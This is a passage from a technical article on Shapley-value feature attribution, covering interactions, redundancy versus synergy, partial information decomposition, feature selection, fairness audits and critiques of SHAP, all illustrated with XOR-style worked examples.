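A rising line means that the feature adds more when other features are present, and a falling line means that other features can replace it. The line's shape can also suggest how many partners a feature needs. It is straight for an XOR bit, which needs one partner, and curves upward for a bit in a three-bit parity, which needs two. With 11 independent features, a random coalition of five of the other ten contains the XOR bit's partner half the time, but contains both of the parity bit's partners only 2/9 of the time.

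Software that samples random orderings already computes these gains, so an analyst only has to record the coalition size with each one. The plot can also show that a feature has no gain when it is added first or last. The noisy copy Q from the earlier XOR example has mean gains of 0, 0.32 and 0 when added first, second and third, which average to its score of 0.107.

### Looking for the partner

A rising line doesn't identify the partner. For that, we can compare the gain of feature i when feature j is present with its gain when j is absent. The difference is the pairwise interaction over a coalition S:

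v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Over the empty coalition, the interaction between two features is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for XOR, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for duplicates and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the additive case. Positive values indicate synergy and negative values indicate redundancy. In the example with A, its copy, B and C, the interaction is +2 for B and C, −1 for A and its copy, and 0 for the other four pairs.

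Computing the interaction between two features twice, once with no other features included and once with all the others included, can distinguish relationships that look alike in one of the two cases.

| Relationship | Over the empty coalition | Over all the other features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | +1 | +1 |
| Three-bit parity | 0 | +1 |
| Two copies | −1 | −1 |
| Three copies | −1 | 0 |
| Additive, independent | 0 | 0 |

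With 20 features, testing every pair for interaction takes 211 payoffs with no other features present and another 211 with all the others present. If a pair has no interaction in the first case but a positive one in the second, the analyst should look for a third feature that takes part in the interaction. In practice, these payoffs come from fitted models, so a search can find only the interactions that the models have learned.

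### Harsanyi dividends

The pairwise interaction over the empty coalition is one of a family of quantities called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a coalition is the worth that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. If the empty coalition is worth zero, a single feature's dividend is its own payoff. For a larger coalition T, the dividend is

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R)

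where the sum runs over all the smaller subsets R of T. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, use dividends to give another definition of the Shapley value, in which each coalition shares its dividend equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ d(T) / |T|

This sum runs over the coalitions T that contain i.

| Relationship | Dividend of X1 | Dividend of X2 | Dividend of the pair | Score of X1 |
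|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 |
| Additive, independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 |

XOR has only one nonzero dividend, which belongs to the pair of inputs. More generally, the parity of k bits has only one, which belongs to the set of all k bits.

Dividends also explain the earlier result for XOR with two copies of X2. X1 forms a pair with each copy, and both pairs have a dividend of 1. Since the three features together are still worth only 1, the triple has a dividend of 1 − 2 = −1. X1 scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each copy scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

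The sign of a dividend is harder to interpret for larger coalitions. With three copies of an informative feature, each copy has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the triple has 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The triple's positive dividend corrects for subtracting the overlap too many times, and it isn't evidence of synergy.

### Interaction indices

The interaction between two features can differ from one coalition to the next. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, averages the interaction over all coalitions S that exclude both features, with weights |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. The index for a pair is the pair's own dividend plus half the dividend of each triple containing the pair, a third of the dividend of each set of four containing it, and so on.

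*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) applies this index to single predictions, producing a table of SHAP interaction values with one row and one column per feature. Each pair's index is split equally between the pair's two cells. A feature's diagonal cell, called its main effect, is its SHAP score minus the sum of the other cells in its row.

For example, the XOR function outputs 1 at X1 = 0 and X2 = 1. Its expected output is 0.5 when neither bit is known or only one is, so the index is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

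| | X1 | X2 | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The main effects are zero, so each bit's entire score comes from its interaction with the other bit. The off-diagonal values are −0.25 when the output is 0, so averages over many cases should use absolute values, as with ordinary SHAP scores, to keep positive and negative values from cancelling.

These tables depend on how the software fills in missing features. In the two-microphone example, the model is X1 − X2, which has no interaction, and the case has X1 = 2 and X2 = 0. If the software draws missing values from their overall distribution, the index is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0. If it draws them from their distribution given the known features, the prediction from X1 alone is 1, so the index is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The table then shows an interaction that the model doesn't contain, with half of it assigned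 to each feature.

### Cancellation and hidden triples

Synergy over some coalitions can cancel redundancy over others. For example, suppose any two of three keys open a safe, but no single key does. For a similar example with data, let Y and r be independent and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and let X1 = r, X2 = r + Y and X3 = r + 2Y, all modulo 3. Each feature is independent of Y, but any two of them determine Y.

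The pairwise interaction of X1 and X2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 without X3 and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index weights these equally, so it is 0 for every pair. The first-in and last-in gains are also 0. But each feature scores 1/3, because its mean gain when added to one other feature is 1. Only the plot by coalition size and the separate interactions with and without the third feature show where this score comes from.

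Three-bit parity causes a different problem, which *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) works out for single predictions. The expected output is 1/2 unless all three bits are known, so every single feature and every pair has a dividend of zero, while the triple has +1/2 or −1/2. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of that, ±1/4. Someone who sees only the pairwise table might conclude there are three pairwise interactions, although no pair gives any information about the target.

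Aghilar and colleagues contrast this with indices that keep each effect at its own order, such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP. These give every pair zero, so a table of pairs contains no trace of the parity. The pairs get zero only if the index has a separate entry for triples. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives a formula for Faith-SHAP with any maximum order. If the maximum is two, the triple's dividend has to be spread over the pairs and single features, because the entries must add up to the total. The formula assigns each pair half of the dividend, again ±1/4, and subtracts a sixth of it from each single feature.

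These indices disagree because Shapley's axioms can be extended to pairs in more than one way. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that more than one interaction index satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null-player condition. It defines its own index by also requiring the entries to approximate the payoffs of all coalitions as closely as possible.

Aghilar and colleagues propose to replace the single number with three numbers per feature:

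- unique: the feature's smallest gain over any coalition
- redundant: the first-in gain minus the smallest gain
- synergistic: the largest gain minus the first-in gain

The three add up to the feature's largest gain. When the payoff is the share of variance explained, the profile separates the three cases described at the start of the section.

| Relationship | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
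| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive, independent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-bit parity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of three keys | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The profile doesn't show how many partners a feature needs, since XOR, three-bit parity and the three keys all have the same profile. It also misses the redundancy among the keys, because their first-in gain of zero leaves nothing to subtract from. For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues separately report the largest positive and the largest negative interaction over all coalitions. For the keys, both have magnitude 1, which shows that each pair is synergistic in one setting and redundant in another.

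They also report that their method recovers up to 411 times as much interaction as pairwise indices when a small neural network learns three-bit parity. Their theorem gives a synergy of 1/2 per feature and an index of ±1/4 per pair, so a factor of 411 can't come from comparing single predictions with the Shapley interaction index. Most of that factor probably comes from averaging positive and negative values over many cases.

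### Telling interaction from dependence

A feature with no first-in gain and a positive last-in gain helps only alongside another feature, but the two may not interact, as in the two-microphone example. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a similar example. Homework adds four points to an exam score, and attending a review session adds two. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but those who do the homework tend to skip the session, so only a quarter of students in total do both or neither.

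Students who attended and students who didn't both average three points, because the two extra points for attending exactly offset the homework points that attendees miss. Attendance alone therefore explains none of the variance. Homework alone explains 2.25 units and the two together explain 3, so attendance has a last-in gain of 0.75. The pairwise interaction is positive even though the score is just the sum of the attendance and homework points.

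The same paper proves that payoffs alone can't always separate the two causes. Let Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1X2, where X1 and X2 are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it. An additive function of two independent features can have the same payoffs. Any method that uses only the payoffs, including dividends and all the indices above, therefore gives the same answer for both.

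König and colleagues solve this by also fitting the best additive model, g1(X1) + g2(X2), and comparing it with the unrestricted one. The variance that only the unrestricted model explains is due to interaction. The rest of the pairwise number is due to dependence between the features.

| Relationship | Pairwise number | Due to interaction | Due to dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | +1 | +1 | 0 |
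| Duplicates | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Homework and review session | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| X1 + X2 + √6·X1X2, correlated | 0 | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The figures are shares of the explained variance. The method also works for one feature against all the others together, which takes only three extra model fits. It can split a Shapley score too, because each gain in the score compares a feature with a group, but that takes many more fits.

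König and colleagues applied the method to last-in gains in two real datasets. Among 6,496 wines, residual sugar was one of the two most important features for predicting quality, mostly because of its relationship with density. Sugar makes wine denser, but the two have opposite effects on quality. As in the exam example, these effects largely cancel unless the model has both features. In 20,433 Californian housing districts, longitude and latitude had the largest gains for predicting prices, mostly from an interaction, since the two coordinates together identify a location.

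The wine data also show why the report should include the first-in gain. Citric acidity was among the most predictive features on its own, but it had almost no last-in gain because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity.

Later work changes the score itself. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model x1 + x2 + x1x2 with standard normal features whose correlation is 0.5. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, the usual conditional payoff gives SHAP scores of 3.25 and −1.75. The second feature has a large negative score even though its value of zero removes every term that contains it. They describe a payoff based on a different kind of projection, which accounts for the dependence and gives scores of 2 and 0, matching the terms of the formula.

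*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) converts the features into independent ones, measures the importance of those, and then distributes it among the original features according to how strongly each independent feature responds to each original one. Two original features that vary with the same underlying quantity can therefore both receive credit. This handles dependence between features, but the result still depends on the chosen conversion.

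Cho and Joseph build on a rule called proportional marginal effects, which keeps proxies from getting credit. In their example, a feature has a coefficient of only 0.001 but a correlation of 0.9 with an important feature. Its share of the total is about 20% under Shapley effects and 0.00005% under the proportional rule.

For two features, the proportional rule divides the total in proportion to their last-in gains. XOR bits still get half each. Attendance at the review session gets 0.75/(3 + 0.75) = 20%, compared with 12.5% under the Shapley rule. The proportional rule therefore removes credit from a feature that duplicates others, but it can increase credit for one that is useful because of dependence.

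### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate redundancy from synergy within the mutual information itself. For two features, it splits the information about the target into a redundant part that either feature provides, a part unique to each feature, and a synergistic part that only the two together provide. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the equations:

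I(X1; Y) = redundant + unique to X1

I(X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X2

I(X1, X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

When the payoff is mutual information, a feature's first-in gain is its unique part plus the redundant part, and its last-in gain is its unique part plus the synergistic part. The Shapley score is the average:

φ(1) = unique to X1 + redundant/2 + synergistic/2

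The score therefore treats redundancy and synergy the same way. The pairwise interaction is the synergistic part minus the redundant part, so it is zero whenever the two are equal, even if both are large.

The decomposition has three equations for four unknowns, so it needs a separate definition of redundancy. In XOR, the choice of definition doesn't matter as long as no part is negative. Each feature alone provides no information, so the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergistic. With duplicates, the two features together provide no more information than either one alone, so the whole bit is redundant.

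Definitions of redundancy disagree in the additive case. Let the features be independent fair bits and let Y = X1 + 2X2, so that each of Y's four values identifies both bits. Each feature provides one bit of information about Y, and the pair provides two. The equations allow any amount of redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, with an equal amount of synergy.

| Redundant | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergistic |
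|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Williams and Beer's original measure gives the last row. Critics objected that two independent bits that record different things can't share information, and proposed rules that force the first row. Liardi and colleagues describe a counterargument. If someone relabels the four values of Y as A, B, C and D, the labels no longer show that Y has two parts, and both features may rule out the same values. The choice depends on whether the structure of the target should matter or only its probabilities.

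Researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches, and Liardi and colleagues find no consensus on which is best. A better formula can't resolve all of the disagreement. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that three properties of ordinary mutual information can't all hold for the parts: no part is negative, relabelling values changes nothing, and the information about a target made of two variables equals the information about one variable plus the information about the other given the first. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) finds that with three features, the parts may not add up to the total under a standard set of axioms.

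The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two features to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a measure that takes less computation, the average over all features of the last-in gain minus the first-in gain. It is +1 for XOR, −1 for duplicates and 0 for the additive case. In the example with A, its copy, B and C, the differences are −1, −1, +2 and +2, so the average of 0.5 does not show the redundancy. The separate differences are more useful, and the side-by-side report already includes them.

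### The objection to equal splitting

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that equal splitting makes the scores uninformative for models that aren't additive. Their example is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full set has a dividend, and every feature's local score is f(x)/d, however much their values differ. With feature values of 0.1, 2 and 50, the output is 10 and each feature scores 3.33.

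Kumar and colleagues compare this with a rule that gives null players zero and splits everything else equally. The rule satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom, but not linearity. For the earlier model 3A + 2B + C, where the SHAP scores were 3, −2 and 0, it would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Few people would accept that as an explanation of a linear model, and Kumar and colleagues consider the Shapley value equally uninformative for a product.

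The equal split is partly justified in the product example. Resetting any factor to its mean of zero reduces the output to zero, and doubling any factor doubles the output. By these standards, the factor of 50 is no more important than the factor of 0.1. But the scores don't show how much the output changes when each feature changes by one unit. Adding 1 to the factor of 0.1 raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the factor of 50 raises it by only 0.2.

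Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to additivity because they see no reason why importance scores should add up to a total when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and they favour a modified last-in gain because it relates directly to the accuracy lost by removing a feature. But when features are duplicated, each copy has a last-in gain of zero even though it is informative.

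Il Idrissi and colleagues treat the equal split as one convention among many. Any set of weights on the orderings produces scores that add up to the total. In the XOR example, if X2 comes before X1 in 80% of the weighted orderings, X1 scores 0.8 and X2 scores 0.2. They see a rule as a way to summarise 2ⁿ payoffs in n numbers, and they think the choice of payoff matters more than the choice of rule.

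If the split is a convention, an analyst can also report the dividends before splitting them. For A, B and C, the report would give 1 to A and 2 to the pair B and C, whereas the Shapley scores give 1 to each feature. This answers the complaint that the scores hide the interaction, but only partly answers the objection about products. The dividend of 10 still doesn't show how the output responds to each factor. To see that, the analyst would need to vary the inputs and look at the model's predictions.

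## Matching the score to the kind of relevance the task needs

### Choosing which features to keep

An analyst who wants to shorten a list of features needs to know how much worse the predictions would be without each one. Screening the features one at a time can't show this for XOR, because each bit has a first-in gain of zero and the screen discards both. A high Shapley score doesn't show it either, because if the best predictor appears twice in a dataset, both copies can rank at the top even though removing either one would leave the predictions just as good.

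Kohavi and John's two degrees of relevance fit the task better, and they can be stated in terms of gains. When the payoff is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, a strongly relevant feature has a positive last-in gain. A weakly relevant feature has a last-in gain of zero but a positive gain over some smaller coalition, and an irrelevant feature is a null player. A positive Shapley score therefore shows that a feature is relevant, but not whether it is strongly or weakly relevant.

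Leave-one-out importance (LOCO) measures the last-in gain, so it picks out the strongly relevant features. But keeping only those features can ruin a model. If a dataset contains X1, X2 and a copy of X2, only X1 is strongly relevant to the target X1 XOR X2, and X1 alone predicts nothing. It is safer to remove one feature at a time and recompute the gains after each removal. Once one copy of X2 is removed, the other becomes strongly relevant, so the procedure stops with X1 and one copy of X2, which together predict the target.

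Even an irrelevant feature can be useful to a particular learner. Kohavi and John give the example of a feature that always equals 1. It carries no information, but a linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need it as an intercept.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, define the MinShap score mentioned earlier as the smallest gain over all coalitions:

MinShap(i) = min over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

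The goal here is a score of zero for any feature that is redundant once all the others are known. In the earlier chain from X1 through X2 and X3 to Y, the smallest gains for X1, X2 and X3 are 0, 0 and 1. MinShap therefore keeps only X3, the only feature needed for the best prediction.

The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature which adds nothing to a coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Suppose it holds and no gain is negative. If the smallest gain is zero, the feature adds nothing to some coalition, so it also adds nothing to the coalition of all the other features, and the last-in gain is zero. Conversely, if the last-in gain is zero, the smallest gain can't be larger, so it is zero too. MinShap is therefore zero exactly when the last-in gain is zero.

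XOR violates null monotonicity, so MinShap gives both bits a score of zero. Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from assumptions about a causal graph. One assumption, faithfulness, says that two variables are independent only when the graph's structure implies it. The graph for XOR has an arrow from each bit to Y, so faithfulness implies that each bit is dependent on Y, but when the bits are fair, each is independent of Y.

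Making the bits slightly unfair restores faithfulness but raises the MinShap score only a little. If each bit equals 1 with probability 0.4, its MinShap score is just under 4% of the variance, while its last-in gain is about 96%. A test on a modest sample could easily miss a score that small. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that near cancellations often break faithfulness in finite samples.

The dataset must also include every common cause. In the earlier example of chewing gum and earache, it omits smoking. Cancer causes neither feature, and there is no cancellation. MinShap still gives earache a score of zero, even though dropping it would make the predictions worse.

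Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated designs with 20 normally distributed features, 3,000 rows and 100 repetitions. It selected features more accurately than LOCO, the Lasso (a linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero) and a test based on correlated residuals. One design consisted entirely of interactions, but the features multiplied together had correlations of 0.5 or 0.9, which gives them first-in gains. For example, the mean of X1X2 given X1 is 0.9 × X1² when the correlation is 0.9, but always 0 when the correlation is zero. Without those correlations, all ten relevant features would have a MinShap score of zero.

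On Californian housing data, MinShap with a random forest kept three features (latitude, longitude and income), while LOCO kept seven of the eight. The mean squared error was 0.346 with MinShap's selection and 0.320 with LOCO's. With XGBoost the gap was much smaller, at 0.328 against 0.326. MinShap's shorter lists were more stable across folds, so it may suit someone who values a short, repeatable list over a little accuracy.

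Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, also use the smallest gain, but their removal rule keeps XOR bits. They call a coalition acceptable if its model performs at least 95% as well as the full model, and they propose removing a feature only if adding it makes some acceptable coalition unacceptable. Adding an XOR bit never does this. However, their procedure first uses mutual information with the target to cut each dataset to at most 100 features, which could remove an XOR pair.

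Across six datasets and five random splits, their method removed 12.5% of the features, and performance fell by an average of 0.0003. Most of the removals came from Madelon, an artificial dataset whose features are mostly irrelevant. The method removed 43.6% of the features there and none from a speech dataset.

When an analyst is deciding which features to drop, Shapley scores are most useful for choosing which ones to examine. The analyst should then refit the model without a feature before deciding to drop it, and should test features as a group if planning to drop several.

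### Criticism of the axioms, and the case for shared credit

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that axioms for dividing a game's winnings suit feature importance. They question why a score should depend on every coalition when most coalitions produce poor models. For example, an XOR bit's share of 1/2 averages its gain of 1 in the full model with its gain of 0 in a model that can only guess. Someone deciding whether to drop the bit needs only the gain of 1.

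Their other main objection is that correlation distorts both Shapley scores and LOCO. Suppose Y = βX1 plus noise, X1 has variance 1, and the other d − 1 features are exact copies of X1. X1's LOCO score is zero, and its Shapley score is β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large. Now suppose instead that X1 has a coefficient of zero in the formula for Y and each copy has a coefficient of γ. X1's LOCO score is still zero, but its Shapley score can be large.

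Verdinelli and Wasserman give that last score as γ²d², which is more than the total explained variance of γ²(d − 1)². Splitting that variance equally gives X1, which doesn't appear in the formula, a score of γ²(d − 1)²/d, or 8.1 when d = 10 and γ = 1.

Their preferred measure divides the last-in gain by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient. For an XOR bit, the gain and the unpredictable variance are both 0.25, so each bit scores 1. With exact copies the measure is 0/0, so the analyst has to merge the copies first.

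Leave-one-out measures are unsuitable for dividing credit. LOCO gives each XOR bit the whole payoff, for a total of 200%, and gives neither of two copies of an informative feature any credit. If two teams each supplied one of the features and had to share a fixed reward, the Shapley rule would give each team half in both cases. Williamson and Feng defended the rule with the example of duplicated information. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that it splits the credit this way but doubt that this solves the problem of correlation.

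Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) describe a similar choice in medical research in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. Adding gene data to a model that already contains clinical variables often improves its predictions very little, which can make the genes look unimportant when the clinical variables already carry much of the same information. They illustrate their alternative with data on 845 colorectal cancer patients, treating the genes as one player.

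The method averages only over orderings in which the genes enter before the disease stage, because genes can affect the stage. This gives more credit to a gene whose effect passes through the stage, and less to a gene that matters only in combination with the stage. For example, if X1 must enter before X2 in XOR, X1 scores 0 and X2 scores 1.

### Reporting a scientific marker

A researcher who reports a marker claims that a measurement is connected with a disease, which is a stronger claim than saying that a model uses the measurement. Haufe and colleagues pointed out this difference for brain imaging in 2014. A linear model can give a large weight to a sensor that only helps to remove noise, as the second microphone did in the earlier example. Someone who reads the weights as a map of the disease could place it in the wrong part of the brain.

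For this reason, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should not count as important if it has no statistical association with the target. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* instead proposes that importance be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the target given all the other features, so a feature that is informative only in combination with others still counts as important. The two rules disagree about several of the features discussed earlier.

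| Feature | Association rule | Conditional rule | Share of explained variance under Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR bit | Not important | Important | 50% |
| Second microphone | Not important | Important | 25% |
| Umbrella, when rain is known | May be important | Not important | 50% or less |
| Flipped copy of an XOR bit | Not important | Not important | 10.7% |

When there are only two features, a feature that adds nothing when it is added last gets at most half of the credit. In the train example, the umbrella gets 18%.

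The association rule, applied to XOR one feature at a time, marks both bits as unimportant, even though together they determine the target. The conditional rule marks both bits as important, but also the second microphone, which records only hum. Neither rule gives the result most researchers would want to report in both cases.

A researcher can separate the two cases by looking for minimal associated sets, which are sets of features that are associated with the target but have no smaller subset that is. The two XOR bits form such a set. The second microphone belongs to none, because the first microphone is associated with the voice by itself. But this criterion would also exclude attendance at the review session in the exam example, even though attending raises scores. The researcher needs to know how the data arose to distinguish attendance from the second microphone.

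Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have built benchmarks to test which methods give importance to suppressors. A 2022 benchmark used 64-pixel images that combined a class signal with a distractor. The two overlapped in part of the image, so pixels that contained only the distractor could help a model cancel noise. Most of the methods tested, including SHAP, failed to distinguish these pixels from the important ones.

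A later benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, added three nonlinear problems and compared many methods across three model architectures. Popular methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge detection. In the benchmark's XOR problem, every image contains a T shape and an L shape, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. No single pixel is associated with the class, but the benchmark counts the pixels of both shapes as important. For this problem, it therefore considers the pixels' association with the class jointly, and a method that applied the rule to each pixel separately would fail.

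Genetics has a practical example of XOR. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has two different versions of exactly one of two unlinked genes. If the two versions of each gene are equally common, half of the population has two different versions of that gene, and the example is exactly XOR. Otherwise, each gene has some effect on its own.

| Frequency of the rarer version, both genes | People with two different versions | Variance each gene explains alone |
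|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 29% |

Pairs with no separate effects should therefore be rare, though pairs with separate effects too small to detect could be more common. Such pairs are hard to find because 500,000 genetic variants form about 125 billion pairs, and a standard correction for testing that many requires a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

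Costanzo and colleagues (2016) built more than 23 million double mutants of yeast and found about 900,000 interactions between genes. In the most striking cases, deleting either gene alone does little harm but deleting both kills the cell. "No separate effect" here means no effect while the other gene is intact. Survival still depends marginally on each gene. If each is missing from half of the cells, independently of the other, either gene alone explains a third of the variance in survival.

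Evidence for such pairs in people is much weaker. In 2001, Ritchie and colleagues linked a combination of four variants to breast cancer without finding a significant effect of any single variant, but they had only 200 patients. In 2014, Hemani and colleagues reported 501 interacting pairs that affected gene activity, and 30 of these replicated. Wood and colleagues then showed that a single unmeasured variant could explain many of the apparent interactions, and Hemani and colleagues later retracted their paper. A replicated interaction can still be an artefact if both samples share an unmeasured variant.

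Standard filters can also hide a pair of features that matter only together. Raskutti and colleagues report that in experiments that switch off one gene at a time, some researchers evaluate models only on genes whose activity changes significantly. This filter would exclude a gene that responds only when two others are switched off together.

A Shapley score can suggest which genes to follow up, but a report should make its claim about the pair, since neither gene is a marker by itself. The researcher should show the disease rate for every combination of the two genes, repeat the result in a new sample, and test whether a nearby variant explains it. If possible, the researcher should then change both genes in an experiment.

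### Auditing decisions for discrimination

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model treats groups differently, so the target is the model's decision, not the outcome it predicts. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) showed how testing one attribute at a time can miss discrimination, a problem they called fairness gerrymandering. This happens, for example, when groups A and B each contain half of the applicants, membership of one is independent of membership of the other, and a lender approves only people who belong to exactly one of them.

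| Approval rate | In group B | Not in group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Not in group A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of a protected attribute. Raskutti and colleagues identify this requirement with the marginal null. The lender meets it for group A and for group B, although it rejects everyone who belongs to both groups or to neither. If the features are the two memberships and the payoff is explained variance, each membership has a Shapley score of 1/2, so the scores show a problem that the parity test misses.

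When the protected attributes are the only features, the scores add up to the variance in decisions that the attributes explain together. This total is zero exactly when every subgroup has the same approval rate. An auditor can therefore compute the total without dividing it among the attributes, and the individual scores only suggest which attributes to look at first.

A large disparity can produce a small score. If the approval rates in the table were 40% and 60% instead of 0% and 100%, the two memberships together would explain 4% of the variance and each would score 2%, though most people would consider a gap of 20 percentage points serious. Scores are even less sensitive to disparities that affect small subgroups. Suppose A and B each contain 10% of applicants, so 1% belong to both, and the lender rejects all of that 1% but approves half of everyone else. Each membership then scores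 about 0.5%.

The scores also leave open which standard of fairness applies, and the lender in the example meets some of them.

| Standard | Does the lender meet it? |
|---|---|
| Equal approval rates for each attribute separately | Yes |
| Equal approval rates in every subgroup | No |
| Equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome (equalised odds) | Depends on the true outcomes |
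| Same overall approval rate if everyone's membership of A were set to the same value, whichever value that is | Yes |
| Same decision for each person if only their membership of A changed | No |

The last two rows both concern counterfactual fairness. Raskutti and colleagues describe it as a condition on the distribution of decisions across the population, and the lender meets that condition. The original definition by Kusner and colleagues compares outcomes for a given individual, and the lender fails it because every individual's decision would flip.

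Removing the protected attributes from a model isn't enough if other features reveal them. An auditor can check for this by making the protected attribute the target and testing whether the remaining features predict it. Two features can jointly reveal an attribute even if neither is associated with it on its own, as in XOR, so testing features one at a time for proxies can miss both.

The auditor should report the approval rate and the number of people in each subgroup, with confidence intervals. This is simple for a few attributes, but ten binary attributes define 59,048 subgroups if a subgroup can be based on any number of them, and many of these will contain hardly anyone. Kearns and colleagues use a learning algorithm to search for the worst subgroup, weighting each disparity by the size of the subgroup. They prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, so failing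 to find a disparity does not guarantee that none exists.

### Explaining one decision

A person whose loan application fails may want to know what guaranteed the refusal or what would have changed it. SHAP scores instead describe the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that people will still read the scores as reasons for the decision, and that the scores can then mislead them. They judge the scores by logical relevance, which requires a feature to belong to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

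Besides the relevant feature with a score of zero described earlier, they found cases in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. In one example, the output is 1 if x4 = 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the first three values guarantee this whatever x4 is, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet it scores +0.17, while each of the others scores −0.12.

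The score of +0.17 correctly describes the average output. The output can be 1 only when x4 = 1, so learning that x4 = 1 raises the expected output. The positive sign also shows that the feature pushes the output away from 0. Huang and Marques-Silva reply, also correctly, that an irrelevant feature is never necessary for keeping or changing a prediction. The disagreement is about which of these facts an explanation should report.

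It is also unclear how often the two conflict. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that at least 65,534 of the 2⁵¹² functions of nine binary features give some relevant feature a score of zero, though they describe their lower bounds as loose. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports similar problems in publicly available classifiers, including decision trees, which is better evidence that the conflict matters in practice.

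The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values fundamentally flawed for explanation and suggested that some sets of features should not count at all. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) instead attributed the problem entirely to the payoff and kept Shapley's rule. Its new payoff is 1 if the known values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise.

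Under this payoff, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is logically irrelevant. Learning another value never cancels a guarantee, so no gain is negative. A score of zero therefore means that the feature never completes a guarantee, so it belongs to no minimal set. In the earlier four-feature example at (0, 0, 1, 1), the minimal sets are features 1 and 2, and features 2 and 4, so only feature 3 scores zero.

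| Feature | Logically relevant | Standard score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.125 | 1/6 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.333 | 2/3 |
| 3 | No | +0.083 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 1/6 |

These shares match those in XOR with two copies of X2, because feature 2 needs either of two interchangeable partners. In plain XOR, only the two values together guarantee the output, so both bits are logically relevant and each has a corrected score of 1/2. The critics and the Shapley score therefore agree on XOR.

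For a model that predicts a number, the analyst has to choose a tolerance, which is how close an output must be to count as the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues use a small regression tree that predicts 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it predicts −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. At (1, 1), the standard scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2, although x1 = 1 alone determines the prediction. The corrected scores depend on the tolerance the analyst chooses.

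| Tolerance | Corrected score of feature 1 | Corrected score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

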